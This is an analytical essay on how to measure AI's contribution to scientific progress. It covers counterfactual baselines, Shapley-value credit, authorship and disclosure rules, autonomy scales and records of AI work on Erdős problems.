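# Measuring how much scientific progress is due to AI rather than to people

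## What it means to credit AI with scientific progress

Attribution means crediting a result, or part of a field's progress, to whoever or whatever brought it about. For most of the history of science, this meant deciding which people had an idea first and which people belonged on the list of authors. Artificial intelligence (AI) has complicated the matter, because AI systems now do research that only trained scientists could do a few years ago. Many of these systems work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. In 2026, AI systems found proofs of several famous mathematical conjectures, and the company Anthropic announced a finding in molecular biology that it credits to its agents.

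Anyone who estimates how much scientific progress is due to AI has to say what they are counting. The possible measures differ so much that a single discovery can score high on one and close to zero on another.

### The steps of a discovery

Scientific research involves choosing a problem, having an idea for solving it, carrying out the idea, checking the result and explaining it to others. Scholars divide this process slightly differently. *AI in Science*, by the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), separates generating questions, ideas and designs from testing. *From Formulation to Articulation*, by Tian and Narayanan (2026), who write about the mathematics of communication and data compression, divides the process into formulation, solution, verification and articulation. In either scheme, AI can do nearly all the work at one step and none at the next.

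A November 2026 paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gives a faster method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that joins all the points of a network. The problem had been open for decades, so people had chosen it long before the AI worked on it. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes a statement by the three that the main ideas came entirely from an AI model. They then verified and simplified the argument.

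The mathematician Ernest Ryu and ChatGPT divided the work differently on a question from 1983 about an optimization algorithm. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), ChatGPT kept giving Ryu wrong proofs that contained useful pieces. Ryu steered the search by checking these proofs and feeding the correct pieces back to ChatGPT, and after about 12 hours of work he had a proof of a simplified version.

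Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an old conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, but no one has yet explained why the result holds. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

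How much of the work each step represents also varies between sciences. In Anthropic's biological finding, 950 agents took 21 hours to identify a repeating pattern around a known enzyme in a library of DNA sequences. In the company's laboratory, the agents read the literature and form hypotheses, and human scientists run the experiments. Some biologists were unimpressed. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) cites a post in which one objected that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. An AI system that supplies an idea and a correct argument has done nearly all the work in mathematics, but may have done very little of it in molecular biology.

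Tian and Narayanan think that adding up the steps and reporting AI's share as a percentage is both very hard and unnecessary. Such a figure "lacks a stable interpretation" until someone says what it measures, and counting by hours, words, proof steps or importance to the result can give different answers. Human and AI contributions also depend on each other. A person's reduction of the problem may make an AI-generated lemma possible, which may then make the rest of the person's proof possible.

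Measuring contributions by volume of output can greatly understate what people did. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) is an unusually detailed record of a physicist supervising a coding agent over 57 sessions while it built about 2,100 lines of software for predicting how galaxies cluster. By line count, the human contribution was roughly nothing. Yet of 15 documented problems, the agent solved ten alone and two more with some help, while the other three needed the physicist. For 33 sessions the agent adjusted coefficients inside a design that could not represent the physics, and some of its outputs were off by 8 to 86 percent. Nguyen then supplied the missing physical concept and proposed a redesign. The agent implemented it in a single session, and the errors fell to 1 or 2 percent. This is only one project, in which the physicist assessed the value of the physicist's own interventions,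 and Nguyen grants that a different agent might have found the solution by searching the reference code harder.

### Four quantities

Claims about AI's role in science usually concern one of four quantities, which are easily confused. Involvement is whether anyone used AI in the work. AI's share of the work is the fraction it did of a stated total, such as hours or proof steps. Its counterfactual contribution is what would have been achieved later or not at all without AI. Its effect on a field's rate of progress is how much faster the whole field advances because of AI.

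All four differ in the case of the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid's speed becomes infinite. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it can. AI was certainly involved, since about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and another model then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean.

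AI agents did nearly all of the final step. But Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed it over several years without AI. They could build singular flows, but only by pushing the fluid with a force that was not smooth enough to meet the terms of the prize. The agents removed that last defect. AI's share of the progress is therefore close to the whole if the count starts in the summer of 2026, but much smaller if it starts with Martínez-Zoroa's dissertation in 2021.

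The counterfactual contribution is less clear. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, who also used AI, had announced results on closely related problems 12 hours before, and had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. Without OpenAI's agents, this pair might have solved the problem soon after. Without any AI, the problem would have gone back to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, with one obstacle left and no way to know how long it would take to overcome. OpenAI also admits that rumours of the rival pair's progress inspired its own attempt, so without them its agents might have spent those 88 hours on something else.

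One solved problem, even a famous one, isn't enough to measure how fast the study of fluids is now progressing. The result has no immediate practical consequences, because the equations treat fluids as perfectly continuous, while real fluids consist of molecules. It may still change how mathematicians study turbulence.

### The choice of baseline

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, defines a contributor's counterfactual contribution as the value of the world with that contributor minus the value of the world without it. For AI, "without" could mean either a world with no AI at all or one with only last year's AI.

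Comparing today's AI with no AI can give a very different answer from comparing it with last year's AI. Geordie Williamson, a mathematician who has used machine learning for years, told Quanta Magazine that he can now do in 20 minutes an experiment that would have taken him two weeks two years earlier. He was comparing language models with older tools, which required so much engineering that mathematicians with no background in machine learning could hardly use them. For most of his colleagues, the older tools were therefore close to no AI at all. The no-AI baseline is the right one for asking how much AI has contributed to science, while last year's AI is the right one for asking whether the newest model has sped things up. The gain over no AI can be huge even if the newest model has added nothing.

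The no-AI baseline also becomes harder to observe over time, because researchers reorganize their work around the tools. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in July 2026 that his way of doing research had nothing to do with that of two months before. Taking the model away from such a researcher for a week disrupts their routine, so their work that week is a poor stand-in for the work of someone who never had the model.

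Another, narrower baseline is the same world without one particular system. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP≠VNP, a conjecture that certain polynomials are impossible to compute efficiently by addition and multiplication. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the releases were about four hours apart. Without Claude, the first proof would have come about four hours later, with a slightly weaker bound. It might have taken a very long time without any AI, because the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had, according to Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher cited in the same report.

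*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that an AI system should get substantive credit when it supplied the essential idea or decisive proof, and did so in a way "without which the discovery would probably not have occurred". Read literally and applied to one system at a time, this rule denies credit to both companies' models, because either would have proved the conjecture without the other. The rule works better when applied to all AI systems together, but then it doesn't determine how to divide the credit among them.

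### Multiple discovery

Two proofs in four hours is a remarkable pace, but it is common for two parties to reach the same result independently. The sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called such cases "multiples" and pointed out that the history of science holds thousands of them; William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 as early as 1922. The usual explanation is that once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated, and enough people are looking at a problem, somebody will solve it. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton had gone further in 1961, holding that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that the ones made only once are the ones that need special explanation.

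If that is right, removing one discoverer usually delays a discovery rather than preventing it. Merton thought this was true even of geniuses, whose discoveries would have been made anyway, but by many lesser scientists. We can similarly ask how many people it would take to match an AI system's results, and how long they would need. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who with three colleagues ran Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, says an expert in the right area might have matched any one of their results in a few months, while the team needed a day or two.

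Merton said that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, and that when too few people work on a problem, a discovery may be far from inevitable within a given period. The economist Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, cites a 1966 survey of scientists and records of protein structures from 1999 to 2017. In both, the chance that someone else was about to publish the same thing was between 2 and 3 percent. If another team has that same chance every year of finding a given missing result, the probability that nobody finds it in 20 years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54 to 67 percent. For an important problem that attracts many researchers, the yearly chance might be 10 percent, which lowers the probability of a 20-year delay to 12 percent.

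Without the people who solved it, a famous problem would generally just have been solved later, but an ordinary paper might have gone unwritten for decades. AI systems do a lot of work on minor problems that few people were trying to solve. Their counterfactual contribution to any one of these may be to avoid a very long delay in a result that few people needed.

AI also makes it harder to say whether discoveries are independent. In July 2026, Ragavan and the team of Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography a little over three hours apart. According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, they had worked separately but used the same OpenAI model. In Merton's cases, two discoverers are evidence that the discovery would have happened without either one. Here the result didn't depend on either team, but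 the model would have been harder to do without, since Ragavan had tried the problem without it a couple of years earlier and failed. A count of simultaneous discoveries will overstate how replaceable AI is whenever the discoverers share a model.

There is little direct evidence of how much later a result would have come without AI, and participants do not always trust their own guesses. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil told Quanta Magazine that he would have found one AI-assisted proof himself given enough time, then said he wasn't sure. Forecasts are another source of evidence. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. The forecasters presumably expected AI to improve and to help, so the nine-year gap reflects how much the proof surprised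 them rather than how much time AI saved. Without AI, the proof might have come far later than 2035.

AI can bring a discovery forward without lastingly raising a field's rate of progress. If AI puts a field one year ahead of where it would otherwise be, and the lead stays at one year, the field is moving at its old speed. If the lead grows by a year every year, the field is moving at twice that speed. In general, a field's speed, as a multiple of its speed without AI, is 1 plus the number of years the lead grows each year. We can't infer that growth from a single early discovery.

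### Dividing the credit

Suppose a field has ten open problems. People working alone would solve two of them, AI working alone would solve one, and the two together solve six. How many of the six are due to AI?

People and AI together solve 6 problems, while people alone solve 2 and AI alone solves 1. So by the counterfactual measure, removing AI loses 4 solutions and removing people loses 5. These losses add up to 9, more than the 6 solutions, because 3 solutions required both people and AI (6 − 2 − 1 = 3) and are counted in both losses. A company can therefore truthfully say that its AI was necessary for 4 of the 6 results, and the scientists can say the same of themselves for 5, but neither figure is a share of the credit.

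The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides credit into shares that add up to the total. Each party's share is what it adds when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could join one after another (two orders if there are two parties).

| Order of joining | People add | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| People first, then AI | 2 | 4 |
| AI first, then people | 5 | 1 |
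| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 |

AI gets 2.5 and people get 3.5, for a total of 6. With only two parties, the rule credits each with what it could do alone plus half of the joint surplus of 3.

The case for averaging the two orders equally is that Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions, which Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) set out in *It Pays to Brag?*. The credits must add up to the total value. A party that never adds anything must get nothing. Two parties that always add the same amount must get the same credit. When two results are combined, each party's credit for the pair must be the sum of its credits for each. Doron-Arad and Mossel note that this last condition is the hardest to defend, because results may depend on one another. One might also object to weighting the two orders equally, because people were doing science before AI was, and engineers trained the AI on what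 people had written. If only the historical order counts, AI gets 4 and people get 2, which also adds up to 6.

The rule also ignores other ways someone could have obtained the same result, which seemed important in the earlier cases. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that credit under these conditions cannot depend on these alternatives unless they already enter the totals. This can give creators bad incentives. In their proof, a creator can either produce something of small value alone or choose a far more valuable version that rests entirely on another person's contribution. The fair rule gives the creator a little credit for the first and none for the second, so a creator who wants credit picks the less valuable one.

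The calculation also requires knowing what people and AI would each have done alone on the same problems, but the record of an actual discovery contains only what they did together.

Even with perfect inputs, the Shapley value describes one moment and does not predict what happens when AI improves. Suppose the next model can solve 5 problems alone and 7 with people's help. AI's credit doubles, from 2.5 to 5, while the field gains only one solution. Now suppose instead that the next model still solves only 1 problem alone but works much better with people, so that together they solve 9. The field gains three solutions, but AI's credit rises only to 4, and people's credit rises from 3.5 to 5 even though they have not improved. AI's share of the total rises from 42 to 71 percent in the first case, where little changed for science, but only to 44 percent in the second, where output grew by half.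 AI's starting credit is 2.5 in both cases, so it can't be used to predict which one will occur. That prediction requires knowing how the combined output of people and AI responds as AI gets better, which economists describe with a production function, an equation that relates inputs to output.

### Takeoff

Such predictions matter most where the research is about AI itself. AI research automation is the use of AI to carry out parts of the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. It could speed up takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, because each new system would help to build the next. Yudkowsky suspects that the methods behind the Riemann proof will extend to making AI better at making AI. Knowing that AI laboratories use AI, or that AI writes most of their code, isn't enough to turn a suspicion like that into a forecast. If the laboratories'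 engineers could have written the code almost as fast, or if everyone is waiting for computing power to run the next experiment, the next system arrives hardly any sooner. Agrawal and colleagues, who treat AI as a technology for making new technologies, warn that a bottleneck at any one stage of research can limit the productivity of the whole. A takeoff forecast therefore depends on AI's counterfactual contribution to AI research, which is how much later the next system would have come without it, and on its effect on the field's rate of progress, which is whether the time saved grows from one generation of systems to the next.

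## Authorship rules, contribution statements and autonomy levels

A paper's author list doesn't show AI's part in the work, because journals don't accept AI systems as authors. In 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidance many journals follow, advised that an AI system cannot be an author because authors have to answer for their work. Caparelli Piochi, in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), lists what this can involve: signing a copyright agreement, testifying in a misconduct investigation, facing sanctions for fabrication and responding to criticism after publication. An AI system can do none of these in its own right. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, adds that we accept scientists' accounts of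 their work partly because they lose credibility if those accounts are unreliable. An AI agent has no reputation to lose, and its explanation may not match how it reached the result.

Authorship rules concern responsibility, so they apply no matter how much of the work AI did. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a mathematical research agent from Google DeepMind. Aletheia produced all the mathematics in a paper on eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry, but the paper does not list an AI as an author. The mathematicians involved think only people should sign papers, even when an AI's contribution would traditionally have earned co-authorship. Authors are also responsible for things no proof checker can guarantee, such as fair credit to earlier work.

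A paper with a human name on it may therefore have involved no AI, or AI may have done all the mathematics. If everyone follows the rule, the number of AI authors is zero in every field and every year. Anthropic departed from the convention in December 2026 by posting a mathematics paper under Claude's name, but a company can do that for one paper and not for the next, so bylines still can't be used to measure AI's contribution.

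### Contributor roles

Many journals also print a statement of who did what. The standard vocabulary is the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), which has 14 roles, including conceptualization, software, formal analysis, writing, supervision and funding acquisition. Only people are given these roles, but the statements may still hold indirect evidence about AI. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, examined the statements in 117,211 papers that PLOS ONE published from 2018 to 2025. Between 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and 2025, the share of a team's members credited with ideation fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share credited with writing fell by 2.7 points. For a team of ten, each drop means about one fewer credited person in every four papers.

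AI may have taken over work that a co-author would once have done. The decline was concentrated in newly formed teams, and established teams hardly changed, which fits the explanation that old habits slow reorganization. But Bianchini and Coroama have no data on which researchers used AI. CRediT statements are also self-reported and sometimes negotiated, and they record whether a person contributed to a role but not how much.

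The same two economists propose an extension, CRediT-AIR, which adds a grade for AI to each of the 14 roles, from 0 (none) to 5 (largely autonomous). They graded their own paper as an example, giving AI a 2 for conceptualization and methodology, its highest grades for software, data curation and visualization, and a 0 for supervision and funding. These grades are much more informative than a byline, but each one combines how much AI did with how closely people supervised it, so there is no obvious grade for a small job that AI did unsupervised. A related scheme, the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy (GAIDeT), focuses on which tasks people handed over and how much oversight they kept.

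Caparelli Piochi objects to the form that disclosure usually takes, a single checkbox for whether the authors used AI. A grammar check and an autonomous hypothesis generator get the same tick. The poster would replace the checkbox with four levels:

- **Tool:** AI executes computations that people specify, and gets a citation or a mention in the methods section.
- **Assistant:** AI suggests options and people decide. The authors acknowledge it and give details of the model.
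- **Collaborator:** AI generates hypotheses and designs experiments, which people validate. The paper carries a structured statement of AI's contribution.
- **Autonomous discoverer:** the core findings originate from AI. The paper has a mandatory section on AI's contribution, and named people take responsibility for it.

Mo would instead have authors declare AI's contributions by category, such as hypothesis suggestion, data analysis or code generation, and name the person responsible for verifying each one. Both proposals keep the ban on AI authors and would have AI's contributions reported outside the author list.

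### A conference with AI authors

In October 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI tried the opposite rule at Agents4Science, an online conference where an AI system had to be the primary author of every paper and people could only be co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three AI reviewers scored each complete paper, human experts also read the best 79, and the organizers accepted 48.

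Every accepted paper had an AI as first author, so the byline again did not distinguish between them. The useful information came from a mandatory checklist, on which authors graded AI's part in four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and carrying out the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. Grade A meant people did at least 95 percent of the stage, B that they did 50 to 95 percent, C that AI did 50 to 95 percent, and D that AI did at least 95 percent.

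| Authors' grades for AI | Complete submissions | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| D at all four stages | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| C or D at all four stages | 56.7% | 55.3% |

People did more in the early stages, and AI did more of the analysis and writing. Fully AI-driven work was less common among accepted papers, which Bianchi and colleagues take as a sign that better papers involved more human work. The evidence for this is thin. At the rate among submissions, about 11 of the 48 accepted papers would have had a D at every stage, and about 7 did. A gap of four papers could easily be chance, and the share of papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage was nearly the same for submissions and accepted papers. An automated check also flagged possibly invented references in more than half of the submissions, which illustrates why editors want a person to answer for each paper.

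The percentages are the authors' own estimates and have no stated unit, so they have the problem that Tian and Narayanan raised about percentage shares in general. They also come from people who chose to enter a contest for AI-led research. We can't use them to estimate AI's share of science as a whole.

### Autonomy scales

Other proposals grade a piece of research by its autonomy level, which is how much of it an AI system carried out without human intervention, rather than by percentages. Most borrow the idea from self-driving cars. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, by Ross King, who led the work on an early robot scientist, has six levels. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, has five. Feng and colleagues use three levels of autonomy for mathematics and a separate scale for the significance of the result. Each column of the table runs from lowest to highest,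 but entries in the same row are not equivalent.

| *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* | *AutoResearch AI* | Feng and colleagues: autonomy | Feng and colleagues: significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: AI performs only the calculations or searches that people request | L0: people do all the research | H: people supply the core mathematics, and AI gives minor help at most | 0: negligible novelty |
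| 1: AI does one bounded task | L1: people lead and AI assists | C: people and AI both contribute something essential | 1: minor novelty |
| 2: AI links several tasks, but people intervene repeatedly | L2: AI executes and people verify | A: AI supplies the core mathematics without essential human intervention | 2: publishable in a research journal |
| 3: AI chooses and runs experiments on a question that people set | L3: AI leads and people assist | | 3: major advance |
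| 4: AI runs a research programme within a broad domain | L4: AI needs no people for routine research | | 4: landmark breakthrough |
| 5: AI finds important problems and invents concepts and methods | | | |

Suppose a mathematician gives an agent a known open question and goes home. Overnight the agent searches the literature, tests examples, tries several arguments and produces a complete proof. The mathematician spends a month checking the proof, finds no errors, rewrites it for human readers and publishes it in a respectable journal.

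Feng and colleagues would grade this paper A2, the top level of autonomy, because posing the question and writing up the answer don't count as essential intervention. It is only L2 on the AutoResearch scale, because a person had to verify the result before anyone could accept it. It best fits 3 on King's scale, because the agent worked in a closed loop on a question someone else had set.

The grades differ because the scales weigh different human acts. If the agent had also written its proof in Lean and a computer had checked it, the paper would come closer to L3 on the AutoResearch scale, but its grades on the other two would not change. If the agent had chosen the question itself, the paper would rise on King's scale but not on that of Feng and colleagues, where it is already at the top. Statements such as "AI has reached level 3" therefore mean little without the name of the scale.

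One grade for a whole project can also hide a lot of variation. Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, propose another five-level scale for mathematics and machine learning, and point out that a researcher may work at different levels on different tasks in the same project. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the developers of an open AI model for mathematics and search graded AI's autonomy in their own work from 1 to 5. Their grades ranged from 2 to 4 depending on the task, and they saw much more room for autonomy in operational tasks than in design. For AI research automation, an average of such grades could hide a bottleneck at the least automated task.

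### Origin and verification

In the hypothetical paper, AI found the argument and a person checked it. The AutoResearch scale lowers the grade for the person's check, while the scale of Feng and colleagues leaves it out. In October 2026 Tian and Narayanan proposed recording the two facts separately. They would grade each result on five scales:

- **Formulation:** whether people posed the problem, AI refined it, or AI originated it.
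- **Solution:** whether AI answered a direct prompt, took part in a long exchange, or worked inside an automated system of tools and agents.
- **Analytical verification:** whether nobody has fully checked the reasoning, the authors have, an independent expert has, or a proof assistant such as Lean has.
- **Numerical certification:** whether any calculations that the proof needs are rigorous, and whether someone has reproduced them or formally verified them.
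- **Articulation:** whether AI or people produced the explanation for human readers.

The hypothetical paper can now be described rather than ranked. People posed the problem, an agentic system solved it, an author verified the reasoning, the proof needed no numerical certificate, and a person wrote the explanation. A key lemma supplied by AI is still AI's contribution after the authors check it. If nobody checks the lemma, any proof that relies on it is unverified, however much of the proof people wrote.

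This separation is useful when the author can't fully follow the argument. Dimitris Papailiopoulos used several AI agents to obtain bounds on how much information can pass through a channel that randomly deletes bits. Exact computer checks support the calculations, but he wrote that he did not fully understand the proof. Tian and Narayanan infer that nobody had completely checked the reasoning that links the calculations to the theorem. They therefore treat the result as provisional, though the project would score very well on a scale that measured only autonomy.

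Separate scales require more information than authors tend to give. When Tian and Narayanan applied theirs to recent papers, they often had to leave entries blank. In one case they knew that GPT-5.5 Pro had found a counterexample to a ten-year-old conjecture, but not whether this took one prompt or a long conversation.

### Importance and counterfactual contribution

An autonomy level describes how people and AI divided the work on a project, not the value of the result. King warns that a system at level 3 may make an important discovery while one at level 5 produces trivial or incorrect work. With no essential human help, Aletheia solved some problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for decades, but Feng and colleagues graded several of these solutions A0 because they were simple enough for a student exercise. Work on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structures of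 proteins, earned a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Yet Caparelli Piochi, who assumes that autonomy and intellectual contribution rise together, uses AlphaFold as the example for the lowest of the four levels.

A separate scale for significance solves this problem but doesn't measure AI's counterfactual contribution, which depends on what other people would have done. One of Aletheia's best results solved a problem that a 2023 book had listed as open, but three mathematicians had already solved it and hadn't yet published. Aletheia's work was autonomous, and Feng and colleagues would have thought it worth publishing as a new result, but mathematicians would have had the theorem anyway. The Navier–Stokes proof would presumably get high grades for both significance and autonomy, though a rival pair was close behind.

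An autonomy grade can also understate how much a result depended on AI. Suppose a conversation with a chatbot leads a mathematician to the key idea for a proof, but the chatbot contributes no mathematics of its own. Feng and colleagues would grade this H, the lowest level of autonomy, even if the research might not have happened without AI. An autonomy scale can't be corrected to capture such cases, because that would require knowing how the project would have gone without AI.

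### How often authors disclose AI use

Contribution statements and autonomy grades rely on authors to report what AI did. Such reporting has become much more common. Caparelli Piochi cites an estimate that 9 to 16 percent of papers at computer science venues in 2023 and 2024 involved AI, while fewer than 3 percent disclosed it. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found disclosures in 64 percent of 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference that encourages disclosure. At EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference, 40 percent of accepted papers included disclosures.

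Most of these statements reveal little about who did the research. Among the ICLR disclosures, 96.5 percent mentioned editing text, 16.1 percent mentioned code and 2.1 percent mentioned synthetic data. But when Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, respondents thought it most necessary to disclose AI's help with synthetic data, theoretical models and new hypotheses, and considered editing among the least necessary uses to disclose. Authors may seldom use AI for the more important tasks, or may seldom admit it. Some statements may not describe the paper at all, since 95 submissions contained the same statement word for word, including the assurance that AI had no part in the ideas.

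We can check authors' disclosures of AI use against software that flags AI-written text, though such software makes mistakes and can't detect AI's help with ideas or calculations. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) covers JAMA Network Open, a medical journal with a disclosure policy. By March 2025, a detector classified 11.2 percent of the journal's publications as containing AI text, but only a small number acknowledged using AI. The detector flagged just 40 percent of the papers that did acknowledge it.

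In *AI and the research assistant*, Fourie (2026) made a similar comparison for economics working papers issued after 2022. About one in eight of the papers flagged by a detector disclosed AI use, and about one in seven of the papers that disclosed it were flagged. So for every paper with both a flag and a disclosure, about 8 have a flag and 7 have a disclosure, counting that paper in each group. That makes about 14 papers with some sign of AI (7 + 8 − 1), half of which disclose it. The true disclosure rate is higher if some flags are false, and lower if some AI use was neither flagged nor disclosed. Economists also disclose different things from computer scientists, and about four in five of their statements mention work such as coding, data preparation or analysis.

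Authors have several reasons not to disclose that they used AI. Caparelli Piochi argues that because AI can't share the credit, researchers gain by hiding its part and claiming all the credit. Readers may think less of a paper that used AI, and an author who admits to using it for translation may reveal to reviewers that English is not their first language. Disclosure rules are also hard to enforce. *Academ-AI* (2024), a collection of journal articles with obvious traces of chatbot text, warns that better detection may only teach dishonest authors to disguise such text. But disclosing AI use in advance can protect an author whose text a detector later flags, and Fourie expects a joint statement by a team to spread any stigma among its members.

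Feng and colleagues say that mathematicians now have a reason to overstate AI's contribution, because doing so brings publicity, and AI's proponents have a reason to do the same. Undisclosed use probably leads people to underestimate AI's role in ordinary papers, and publicity may lead them to overestimate it in famous ones, so no single correction would fix both errors. As a partial remedy, Feng and colleagues accompany some papers with a short "interaction card", which lists who did what, in order, and links to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for a paper on networks records that one AI system proved a first inequality, Aletheia then outlined a proof of a harder extension, and the human authors worked out the details and found simpler proofs. Other mathematicians can use the transcripts to judge whether the outline contained the crucial ideas.

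## Records of individual discoveries

An interaction card covers one paper, so comparing AI's part in many discoveries requires a record that describes every case in the same terms and is corrected as new facts come out. The best record of this kind covers the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand questions when he died in 1996.

### The Erdős problems

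Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started collecting Erdős's questions in early 2023. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom meant the list for his own use and put it on a website so he could reach it from anywhere. Other mathematicians began using it, and later so did people who wanted to test AI models. As claims about AI's work on the problems accumulated, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public list of AI's contributions to them.

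Tao's list separates solutions that AI produced by itself from those that people and AI produced together. It lists smaller contributions separately, such as finding an old solution in the literature or putting a known proof into Lean. If somebody finds an older solution to a problem that AI had apparently solved first, the list records that too.

The problems on the list differ in difficulty by orders of magnitude, so the number solved means little unless we know which ones they were. Some may be "open" only because people have neglected them, and older solutions keep turning up. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains that in practice "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems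 on the site whose solutions were already in print. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math* reports that about 100 problems moved to "solved" with AI's help in the following months, mostly through literature searches. Finding a lost proof is useful, but the credit for the mathematics belongs to whoever wrote it.

The study by Feng and colleagues is valuable because it includes the failures. In December 2025 they ran Google DeepMind's Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems the site then listed as open. Aletheia's built-in checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Human graders set 12 aside as ambiguous and found that 137 of the other 200 were fundamentally flawed. The remaining 63 were technically correct, but 50 of them answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Sometimes the website or Erdős had left out a condition, but more often Aletheia's answer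 used the wrong meaning of a technical term. Many of these unintended questions had trivial answers.

That left 13 problems, which fall into four groups:

| What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|
| Found the first known solution | 2 |
| Found the first known solution to one part of a problem | 3 |
| Solved a problem that turned out to have a published solution | 3 |
| Found a published solution | 5 |

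Five of the results were new, as far as anyone knows, and the other eight were already in the literature. The count of new results was originally nine, but it fell as the team and outside experts kept finding earlier work. A 1981 paper had answered one of the 13 problems in an offhand remark, and its authors apparently didn't realize that they had solved an Erdős problem. Another problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 test for selecting China's olympiad team. Feng and colleagues spent more effort on searching the literature than on any other step, and they still call their count of new results an upper bound. They think it highly plausible that people had found all five solutions years ago and hadn't considered them worth publishing. A model may also reproduce an argument from its training data without attribution, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

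Five new results from 700 problems is a success rate of 0.7 percent, and none of the five would have been enough for a research paper on its own.

In January 2026 Tao said that, in the results up to then, the more AI had been involved in a solution, the easier or less novel the solution tended to be. AI working alone had produced short proofs by standard techniques. It had also improved existing proofs and, in some collaborations, supplied key steps of moderately difficult ones. People had solved the hardest problems by mostly traditional means, using AI for things like code, pictures and references.

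This pattern broke down within months. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that the disproof came up while the company was evaluating an unreleased model. Bloom had earlier criticized using his website to measure AI, because many of the problems AI solved were obscure. But he calls this result, and AI solutions to two other famous Erdős problems, a watershed.

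On October 6, OpenAI released results on hundreds of open problems across mathematics. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The problems include 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), though AI models made that ranking. A high degree of AI involvement is no longer evidence that a problem was easy.

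### A fixed list of problems

A list of announced solutions doesn't show how often AI succeeds. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) summarizes a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians in which Tao made this criticism of the evidence about AI. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what these cost. It is also unclear how far mathematicians steered the model and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

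To get around these problems, Bloom and Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, fixed the list in advance. From the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, Bloom picked 68 conjectures that he considered the hardest and most interesting, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. AI models try to prove or disprove them in Lean. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, without human help, and can spend at most $300 and 72 hours on it. A model trained before August 2026 can't have memorized the answers, since none existed.

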